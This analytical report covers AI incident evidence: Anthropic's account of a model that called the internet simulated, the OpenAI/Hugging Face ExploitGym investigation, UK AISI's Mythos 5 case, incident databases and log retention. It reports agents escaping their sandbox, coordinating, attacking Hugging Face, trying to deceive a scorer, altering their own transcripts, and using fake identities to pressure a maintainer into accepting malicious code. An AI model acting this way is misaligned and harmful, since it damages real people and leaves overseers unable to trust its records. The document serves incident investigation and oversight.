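- **Raw record:** at action 81 the model wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", and at action 82 that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.
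- **Judgment:** a named version of a grader labelled action 82 "describes environment as simulated".
- **Conclusion:** an analyst thinks that the model explained away evidence in order to continue, citing both actions and the replay experiments.

### Disclosing before the analysis is finished

Anthropic had a reasonable case for publishing an interpretation early. It began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published three days later. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic could tell them privately what had happened. But other developers needed to know that they should check their own test environments, and they would not have learned that from thousands of pages of transcript. The most practically useful finding, that a misconfiguration had left internet access open, was itself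 an interpretation, and it has held up.

Anthropic also said that the report reflected its current understanding and might change. If Anthropic had waited until September for a better explanation, other developers would have gone another six weeks without the report's warning.

But Anthropic could have disclosed promptly without using the word "believed". "The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation" would have taken no longer to write and would still be true. Anthropic also did not have to decide within a week whether the failure was mainly operational, a reading that happened to suit the company. Reporting and interpretation can be done at different times, as they were for a separate incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The institute reported that incident on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed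 on 23 October.

Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. METR can check more under its agreement with Anthropic, which is initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers all four incidents, includes transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. With that access, METR can investigate whether Anthropic chose the right runs to examine, which readers can't judge from one published transcript.

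Factual errors were much easier to correct than the claim about belief. The day after the September report appeared, Anthropic added a dated note at the end listing two corrections: the malicious code had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. The July report also has a dated note, from 3 August, but it only corrects the name of an evaluation. The text still says that Claude "believed", with no note beside the word to say that Anthropic has withdrawn the claim. The Next Web's coverage of the September report still summed up the cause as a false statement to the model, adding that "the model believed it".

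## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

Anthropic's researchers changed their minds about a model's beliefs, but they could rely on their transcripts. The people who investigated OpenAI's larger incident that summer could not rely on the transcripts, because some parts were missing and others were false.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a server that supplied software packages, and some found a route to the internet. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for ways to deceive the test's automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical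 report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and by the end had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

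### Evidence that grew between visits

OpenAI originally planned one visit, at the end of July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and asked for more, for a total of about 285. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A set chosen this way will contain many attackers, but it can't be used to estimate how many the search missed.

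On the second visit, in early August, Wijk and colleagues measured the gap by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writer's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

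For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected simply because their text contained the board's address. A new sample of 100 messages gave a much better result. The investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, and failed to trace one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. Because the sample was fairly small, the true shares could plausibly be as low as 95 and 86 per cent.

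The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It could not detect agents that communicated only somewhere else.

The wider dataset also changed the findings. The investigators learned on their third visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations. The investigators had been willing to publish after the first visit with a warning about incomplete data, but they would then have treated the transcripts as intact.

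### What counts as a message

Even the figure of 70,000 messages depends on interpretation. The board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues used text patterns to reassemble the files and sort the rest. A second collection they built from the transcripts was larger, at about 110,000 messages, probably because it included some duplicates and many messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

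The definitions are easy to confuse. One table gives 63,363 "semantic messages" for the main period and describes them as messages in any of the content categories, but that total includes only information, questions and results. Adding coordination messages and automated logs gives 70,288. Readers can spot the discrepancy because the investigators also published the count for each category.

### Times that nobody logged

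The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by counting steps, which assumes that every step took equally long. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, step 120 would get a time of 14:10.

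The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method is somewhat less accurate than this test suggests, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually has another known time close to it. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated ten of these times by counting steps, and those estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

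An error of a few minutes hardly affects a chart of activity per hour, but it can make two discoveries appear in the wrong order. The method also placed one apparent transcript alteration before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues think this is a mistake. The estimated time may have been far off, the transcript may have been out of order, or the classifier may have mistaken something else for an alteration. An archive should keep estimated and logged times in separate fields so that later readers can tell which they are using.

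### Activity that was never captured

Some of the gaps came from resets of the agents' environments. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed the most recent part of its transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of transcripts also stopped early.

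The missing few per cent of activity may not be typical of the rest. Wijk and colleagues saw weak evidence that some resets followed the agents' own experiments with tampering. If so, the behaviour the researchers most wanted to study could be more common in the missing activity than in the surviving records.

The board was also an incomplete record, because agents communicated through other parts of the server and outside services as well. An earlier board went out of use when OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so those messages may still exist, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

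### A record that the agents could write to

Wijk and colleagues found passages altered by the agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. The researchers doubt that they missed a far more ambitious one, because they would then expect to have seen some cases in between. The AI classifier that produced the count missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

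The agents' reasoning suggests that they falsified the record because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not running such a check.

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, appears to contradict the finding. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if those graders and monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking it.

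A raw record can therefore be false, and its reliability depends partly on whether the observed system could write to it or someone captured it independently. In the online shop, the transcript contains the payment tool's confirmation of a $64 refund. If the agent could change what the tool appeared to return, the shop would need its bank statement to check whether any money had moved.

Storing the log out of the agent's reach helps. Agents often edited log files inside their own environments, but this did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. Even a securely stored log, though, will contain false information if it copies it from a place the agent controls. Hashes and chain of custody would have verified the altered passages along with everything else. Wang and colleagues' label "instrumented", for links that the running system emits, would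 not have revealed the alterations either. An archive entry for a transcript should also list the parts the agent could have influenced.

Independent records exposed the incident. A security tool raised the alert on 19 July after detecting unusual use of credentials. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face had separately reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

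A record is also less reliable if the agents it describes could have altered it. Agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think it unlikely that anyone materially changed the board, but they can't rule it out. Continuously copying the board to a system the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of this doubt. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it has since begun adding sensors on host machines and monitoring its networks more consistently, and that it is improving how it collects security logs.

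### Marking quotation, paraphrase and guesswork

Wijk and colleagues had put more than 100 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. For the public version OpenAI set a limit of thirty, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and used a notation that keeps the layers visible:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks | The agent's own words |
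| `{curly braces}` | The investigators' paraphrase |
| `<angle brackets>` within a paraphrase | A part whose meaning they were unsure of |
| `[square brackets]` | A description in place of the original wording, or a detail withheld |

In one paraphrase, an agent notes that its access has stopped working, `<maybe due to service maintenance or another reason>`. The reader can be fairly confident that the agent noticed the failure, but much less confident about the agent's explanation for it. The investigators left out another passage because they understood it so poorly that a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision".

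This convention is useful and easy to adopt in an ordinary incident report, but it still loses information. For example, several paraphrases begin with `[Excitement]`, so nobody could use them to study how strongly the agents reacted. Readers also can't tell from the braces whether a paraphrase is accurate. If each paraphrase had a transcript identifier and line number beside it, anyone who later gained access to the transcripts could check it.

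*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning. The company's shorter post quotes more than a dozen passages, though OpenAI chose them.

### The misreading of "PHASEONE"

An exact quotation can still mislead someone who lacks the context. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the message board and in the agents' reasoning. The investigators at first thought it meant a phase of one of the agents' large joint projects, a sensible guess because the agents also wrote about owners, deadlines and holds.

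On the third visit they learned that what they had first read as a stage in a plan was the name of one of the most important participants. The agent that founded the board had called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task took a similar name and became a leading organiser, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

The investigators could correct the mistake because the larger set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to its author and see that each name usually belonged to one agent. They also needed the original wording. If an AI summariser had replaced "PHASEONE" with "the first phase" throughout their database, a search for the name would have found nothing. Wijk and colleagues describe the mistake in a footnote, which helps readers judge how far to trust their other interpretations.

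### Analysis by a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were three million, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need almost a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident had also run on Sol, and the rest had run on an internal research model.

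The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not clearly say that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious.

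Wijk and colleagues write that they may have missed other errors, that their impressions probably reflect Sol's biases, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception by Sol. They add that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. Greenblatt called the work, half in jest, a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the investigators do not believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm it.

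These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The investigators could check a reported example by opening the transcript. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. The investigators could remove the false hits by reading the ten passages, but they could not tell from them how many real cases the search had missed. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans has the same problem, because Sol may have missed some attempts.

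The investigators could have estimated how many examples their searches missed by planting known ones among the transcripts, as Anthropic did with its monitor. They could also have repeated the most important searches with a model from another developer, which seems wise given that Claude judges had mislabelled other Claude models' refusals. Neither check would have required people to read every transcript.

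### OpenAI's control over the investigation

The agreed period for the outside analysis began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the wrong start date, saying that OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on the seven questions the analysis would cover, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

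Critics have objected that nobody should call such an investigation independent, especially when the investigators need the company's goodwill to see the evidence from its next incident. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they say OpenAI answered questions openly and expanded the data at their request.

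As a safeguard, they also negotiated a statement on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers have to take their word for this, but the statement would make it hard for OpenAI to remove an important finding without anyone knowing.

The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI says one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, more than a month before the attack. The public has only OpenAI's account of why this did not lead to an earlier response.

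### The access METR wants after incidents

Before this investigation began, METR had set out what access it thought investigators should get. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or at least review the investigation of the worst ones. The table compares METR's proposals for access with what the investigators received.

| Proposed access | What the investigators had |
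|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Classifiers run over training data | Outside the scope |
| Ablations, which remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report describes an investigation of this narrower kind.

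The lack of access to the main model matters most for claims about motive. Anthropic could test its explanation by experimenting on edited transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues could only read what the agents had written about their reasons. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so it could still allow experiments like Anthropic's.

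## How AI incident databases store reports, classifications and causes

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, but the editors of public incident databases usually have none, because they collect what other people have published about an event. One prominent example, the AI Incident Database (AIID), held more than 750 incidents by 2024, supported by over 3,000 reports, and its incident numbers have since passed 1,600.

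### Reports, incident numbers and classifications

The database has three layers, which McGregor described early in its history in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). A *report* is a published document, often a news article, whose text the database archives. An *incident* is a numbered entry that groups all the reports about one event. A *classification* is a tag that someone chooses from a *taxonomy*, an organised set of categories, and attaches to an incident or report.

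Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 reports on the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner. People disagreed about how much technology or human error was to blame, and the database could store both views without recording either as correct.

Outside groups write and manage the taxonomies. In McGregor's mock-up, a fairness charity could apply the tag "Fairness:RacialBias" and a business consultancy the tag "Industry:Policing", and each would control only its own tags. This was partly meant to avoid disputes within the Partnership on AI, which then ran the database and whose board included technology companies and non-profits that often disagreed. Incidents at first had no titles, partly because the members would have struggled to agree on them. Editors now write a title and a short description, and use words such as "reportedly" for claims they are passing on.

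McGregor contrasts these "subjective" classifications with "objective facts", which he says include a report's title, source, author and publication date, and the incident's date and number. Anyone can check a title or an author against the original article, but the incident's date and number depend on an editor's decisions about when the event began and which reports belong to it.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is very hard to date and count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could enter the scandal once or once for each family, and this choice would greatly change a chart of incidents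 per year.

The database handles repeated failures by grouping some events as *variants* of a known incident. A variant has the same causes and AI system as the known incident, and similar harms. An editor who follows this definition strictly has to judge the cause before deciding whether to create a new incident, so that judgement can affect the number of incidents recorded.

Software can help link new reports to existing incidents, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method that does this by the meaning of their text. Text similarity can also produce very poor matches. For an incident in which AI agents attacked real software projects, the database's similarity tool returned a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant and a facial recognition trial at the Notting Hill Carnival. An editor had separately picked a much better match, in which a Meta model exploited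 a real outside service during a cybersecurity test.

### Known and potential causes

Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a taxonomy for recording informed guesses without presenting them as facts. The taxonomy is called GMF because it covers the system's goals, the methods behind it and the technical causes of the failure.

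In incident 72, a social media site's software translated a man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him. An annotator using GMF would work roughly like this:

1. She marks the passages in the reports that mention the system's purpose, its technology or the harm.
2. She picks a classification, such as the goal "Translation", and links it to the passages that support it.
3. She marks it "known" if she is nearly certain, or "potential" if she is less sure but still thinks it likely.
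4. She adds a comment explaining her choice.

The news reports make the goal clear, but not the reason for the mistranslation. She might enter "Distributional Bias" (roughly, training data that represents some cases badly) as a potential cause and explain why she suspects it. A reader who doubts this can check the passage and her reasoning.

Many of the classifications are such guesses. In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 49 per cent of classifications as known. Each incident had on average 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known. If all the goals were known, only about 39 per cent of the methods and failure causes were known.

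Before choosing a cause, the annotator looks up how others classified earlier incidents with the same goal. This helps when the reports contain little technical detail, but it may make the guesses look better supported than they are. If the first few translation incidents list "Distributional Bias" as a potential cause, later annotators will be more likely to choose it too, and a researcher may then mistake the resulting pattern for a finding about translation software. Annotators could record a first choice before looking at the earlier incidents, as fingerprint examiners can record their analysis of a crime-scene print before seeing a suspect's.

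By 2024 annotators had applied GMF to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. A second taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, focuses on types of harm and covered 214 incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators using this second taxonomy still differed in how they classified incidents after several rounds of clearer definitions and examples.

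### News articles in place of logs

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC draw primarily on news and trade media. The main weakness of this design is that news articles already contain judgments and conclusions, yet the database stores them as raw data. Even when the archived copy is accurate, a reader often can't tell which sentences came from a log, which from a company's press office and which from the reporter's inference.

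News coverage also determines what enters these databases. McGregor treats the number of reports as a rough measure of interest, since heavily covered incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both. Ten articles about one failure may all repeat the same press release, so they aren't necessarily ten independent pieces of evidence that it happened as described.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish between information that outsiders can't get and information that nobody can get. A company may know which model version it was running and decline to say. But its logs may have missed the event, or someone may have destroyed them. It may also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. A legal duty to report would therefore fill only some of the gaps. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the database's core editing method does not explicitly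 address this kind of uncertainty, which they leave to taxonomies such as GMF. Most incidents had no GMF classification in 2024, so readers of those incidents had to rely on words like "reportedly" for signs of uncertainty.

### The OECD's form and the aviation report

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, some mandatory, covering such things as the event, the harm and the AI system involved. Governments that use the same criteria can compare reports more easily. A developer with access to logs could also file a report directly, without waiting for news coverage.

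A form built on common questions can still mix facts with judgments. The date of an event may come straight from a log, while its severity is somebody's assessment. A country adopting the framework could store each answer with its source and a marker like GMF's "known" or "potential".

Aviation accident reports follow a stricter format. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency ICAO, divides the body of a final report into factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The analysis should use only information documented in the factual part. An investigator who argues that a pilot misread a display must therefore first record evidence of what the display showed. Under this rule, the online shop's analyst could not have written "deliberately ignored the refund policy" without first recording some evidence of intent.

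Aviation investigators can also obtain far more information than the AIID's editors. Annex 13 gives them access to the wreckage, the flight recorders and air traffic control records. It states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and it restricts other uses of cockpit voice recordings. This makes people more willing to cooperate. Pittaras and McGregor contrast aviation's long history of mandatory reporting with AI, where they had to infer causes from public documents.

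Investigators can disagree even when they have good data and a strict report format. They had the flight recorders from the 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, but Ethiopia's final report attributed a faulty sensor reading to electrical problems, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a foreign object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. Annex 13 lets participating states ask for their comments to appear with the final report, so readers can compare rival conclusions against the same flight data. They can't do this with two news articles that rely on different anonymous sources.

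### One test, 122 runs and 19 actions

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 is unusually well documented in public because the organisation that held the transcripts investigated it and published its findings. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

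According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried in the worst run to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The model created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused.

The table breaks down the runs. UK AISI gives the totals and the number of actions by each model, and Anthropic gives the nine affected Mythos 5 runs.

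| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 | 122 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |

The AIID counts this as one incident, but it could also be counted as ten bad runs or 19 bad actions. Across all models, 8 per cent of runs went wrong, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5 alone. Dividing Mythos 5's bad actions by its runs gives 40 per cent, but this is not a failure rate because some runs included more than one bad action.

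UK AISI stresses that the 19 "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The number also depends on how the activity is divided into actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report that shows a single run with emails to both maintainers and five file transfers. The same transcripts could give a higher total if every email and file were counted separately, or a lower one if each plan were counted once.

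Runs are the best of these units for estimating a rate, but they were not independent, because later agents found and used public messages, accounts and instructions that one agent had left on GitHub. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, the true rate of bad runs could plausibly have been from 11 to 35 per cent, and the contact between agents makes the rate even less certain. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. Separate counts for runs with faulty and correct prompts would help predict how often bad runs will happen again.

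The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still misbehave more than a quarter of the time.

### Which statements came from the log

Several kinds of statement appear side by side in accounts of the incident:

| Statement | Kind | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public project | Raw record | Transcript and GitHub's own records |
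| The proposed code was malicious | Judgment | Reading or running the code |
| The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions | Judgment | Transcripts, compared with the intended scope |
| The incident caused no known real-world harm | Conclusion | Searches and contact with those affected |
| The agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task | Conclusion | Its actions and written reasoning |

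Calling the behaviour "unsanctioned" is a judgment, because UK AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or to keep their attacks off the open internet. Few people would dispute the word for the fake identities, but it is more debatable for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model routed its attack tools through public tunnelling services. Someone who thought this acceptable in a test with internet access would count fewer than 19.

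The sources disagree most clearly about harm. UK AISI wrote in August that its investigations "have not evidenced" any real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. On 5 September, the AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 1633* described the outcome similarly, but an "alleged" field on the same page listed software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as those the systems had "harmed". The database's definition of an incident includes near misses, but this field apparently could not record one. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a UK AISI blog post from October, stated that "no real-world harm was caused". This is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of harm, and the post gives no new evidence for it.

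Smaller details also differed between accounts. The AIID put the start on 26 July, a day later than UK AISI did. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* dated the whole challenge to 28 July, the day of the alert. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that the institute had confirmed "cyber attacks", a narrower term than "unsanctioned actions", which also covered messages offering to collaborate with other agents.

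The AIID entry linked to four reports on 5 September, three from news outlets and one from UK AISI. An editor's note also linked to the technical report, so a careful reader could find the better evidence. The public traces on GitHub were harder to check because UK AISI had worked with the company to remove what the agent left behind. Removing malicious material was sensible, but it made the investigators' copies more important.

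### What the October replays changed

In August, UK AISI declined to say how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real, and so avoided a retraction like the one Anthropic had to make about a separate set of incidents. The transcripts contained conflicting evidence. In one published passage, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but then treated the developers as part of the exercise.

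Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study by the institute. They compacted the transcript into a summary at the point where the agent was about to submit its code, then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either asked the model directly about the maintainer or let it continue, with another AI model inventing the outside world's responses.

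The original summary made the same kind of mistake as the shop's database. It put the model's interpretation into text that the model would later rely on as a record of its work, calling real people "personas" and describing parts of the environment as a "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in every experiment. Mythos 5 still continued the attack, so the labels can't be the whole explanation, but without a comparison using the original wording, nobody knows how much they contributed.

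After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. They understandably found those three worrying, but it also matters that an explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than evidence that the victim was real.

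Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the project as a sign of a planted target in 90 per cent of its answers, although many programmers keep such a file to instruct an AI coding assistant. In 12 per cent of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although that was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue.

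That one-sidedness is suggestive, but the researchers knew the maintainer was real when they compiled the list, so they may have overlooked poor arguments for the correct answer. Running the same questions about a simulated maintainer would test whether the model's bad arguments always favour carrying on or only favour "simulated".

Claude Opus 5 classified all the outputs, although it was one of the models under study and came from the same developer as Mythos 5. "Continuing attacking" included preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one, so these percentages can't go in the same column as the 19 actions. The gap between answers and behaviour also depended on the question. Six of seven models frequently continued the attack when given summaries that, in separate trials, led them to answer that it would harm real people. The gap was clear in only three models when the question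 was whether the maintainer was real.

A second experiment used 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The 60 per cent does not correct the original 21 per cent, because the new trials began with a summary of failed attempts at the task and counted only one kind of attack. Opus 5.5's zero is also hard to interpret, because newer Claude models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

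The study gave fairly good support for a conclusion about the model's reasoning, which had been an open question, and made an innocent misunderstanding a much less likely explanation. It did not change the original transcripts or the counts of 122, 10 and 19. The AIID could attach the study to incident 1633 as another report without changing the earlier ones.

A GMF annotator could then add a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The annotator would therefore mark this cause as "potential" for now.

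## How long outputs and verdicts are kept

The UK AI Security Institute could replay its July incident in October because it still had the transcripts. Many companies would not have had them. When a company calls a model over the internet, the company can log the exchange, and the provider may also keep a copy. Under their standard terms, the two largest developers delete their copy after about a month unless a classifier flags it, but they can keep the classifier's score for years.

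### Terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days when business customers use its API (the interface other software uses to call the model). If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same two limits apply to consumers, according to *How long do you store my data?*.

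OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier outputs together in what it calls abuse monitoring logs. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. It gives no separate retention period for classifier outputs.

| | Anthropic API | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged text | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
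| Flagged text | Up to 2 years | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| What zero data retention removes | Text, unless flagged | Text, with exceptions |

These retention periods are all upper limits. Anthropic could delete a flagged chat after a week without breaking its terms, so an auditor can't count on finding it.

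*Zero data retention* is an arrangement in which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses once it has answered. The provider may still keep its judgments about them. Anthropic keeps its classifier results for these customers, and it may keep flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from its logs, but it describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so it may well keep them. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models while it investigates a severe risk.

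Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to Claude and other models, and Amazon, not Anthropic, handles the data there. Amazon has told customers that Bedrock does not store their prompts and completions unless they turn on logging. However, Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires 30 days' retention on every platform for the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series. On Bedrock, that text stays inside Amazon's systems. Anthropic refers customers to Amazon for other terms, including how long any classifier results are kept.

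Agent records can last much longer than chat records. Transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agents last until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also offers businesses a compliance service that, by default, keeps transcripts of coding sessions run on employees' own machines for six years. A customer that wants to audit an agent may therefore have records going back well beyond the standard 30 days, provided it chose the right product beforehand.

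### What an auditor can test in year three

Take the company whose classifier raised 18,990 flags among 10 million outputs in May. About 9,000 of the flags were real violations, and the classifier missed another 1,000. Suppose the company had kept everything for as long as Anthropic's schedule allows.

| Time since May | What survives | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | All text and scores | False alarms and misses |
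| 12 months | Text and scores of flagged outputs | False alarms only |
| Year three | Scores of flagged outputs | Counts and dates |

In year three the auditor can check whether the company reported the right number of flags and whether that number jumped in a particular week, but she can't find out how many flags were correct. If the stored scores averaged 0.9 and she assumed the classifier was well calibrated, she would estimate about 17,100 real violations, nearly twice the true number, and nothing in the archive would show the error. She also can't rescore the outputs with a better classifier, because she doesn't have their text.

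She could raise the threshold and count how many flags would remain, but she couldn't lower it, because the scores below it are gone. Anthropic's current wording limits the seven-year period to flagged chats. Its older *Data input controls and audit* gives seven years for scores from all products, without that limit. With an archive of every score, she could also lower the threshold and check whether scores across all traffic shifted when the company updated its classifier, but she still couldn't tell from the archive which scores were right.

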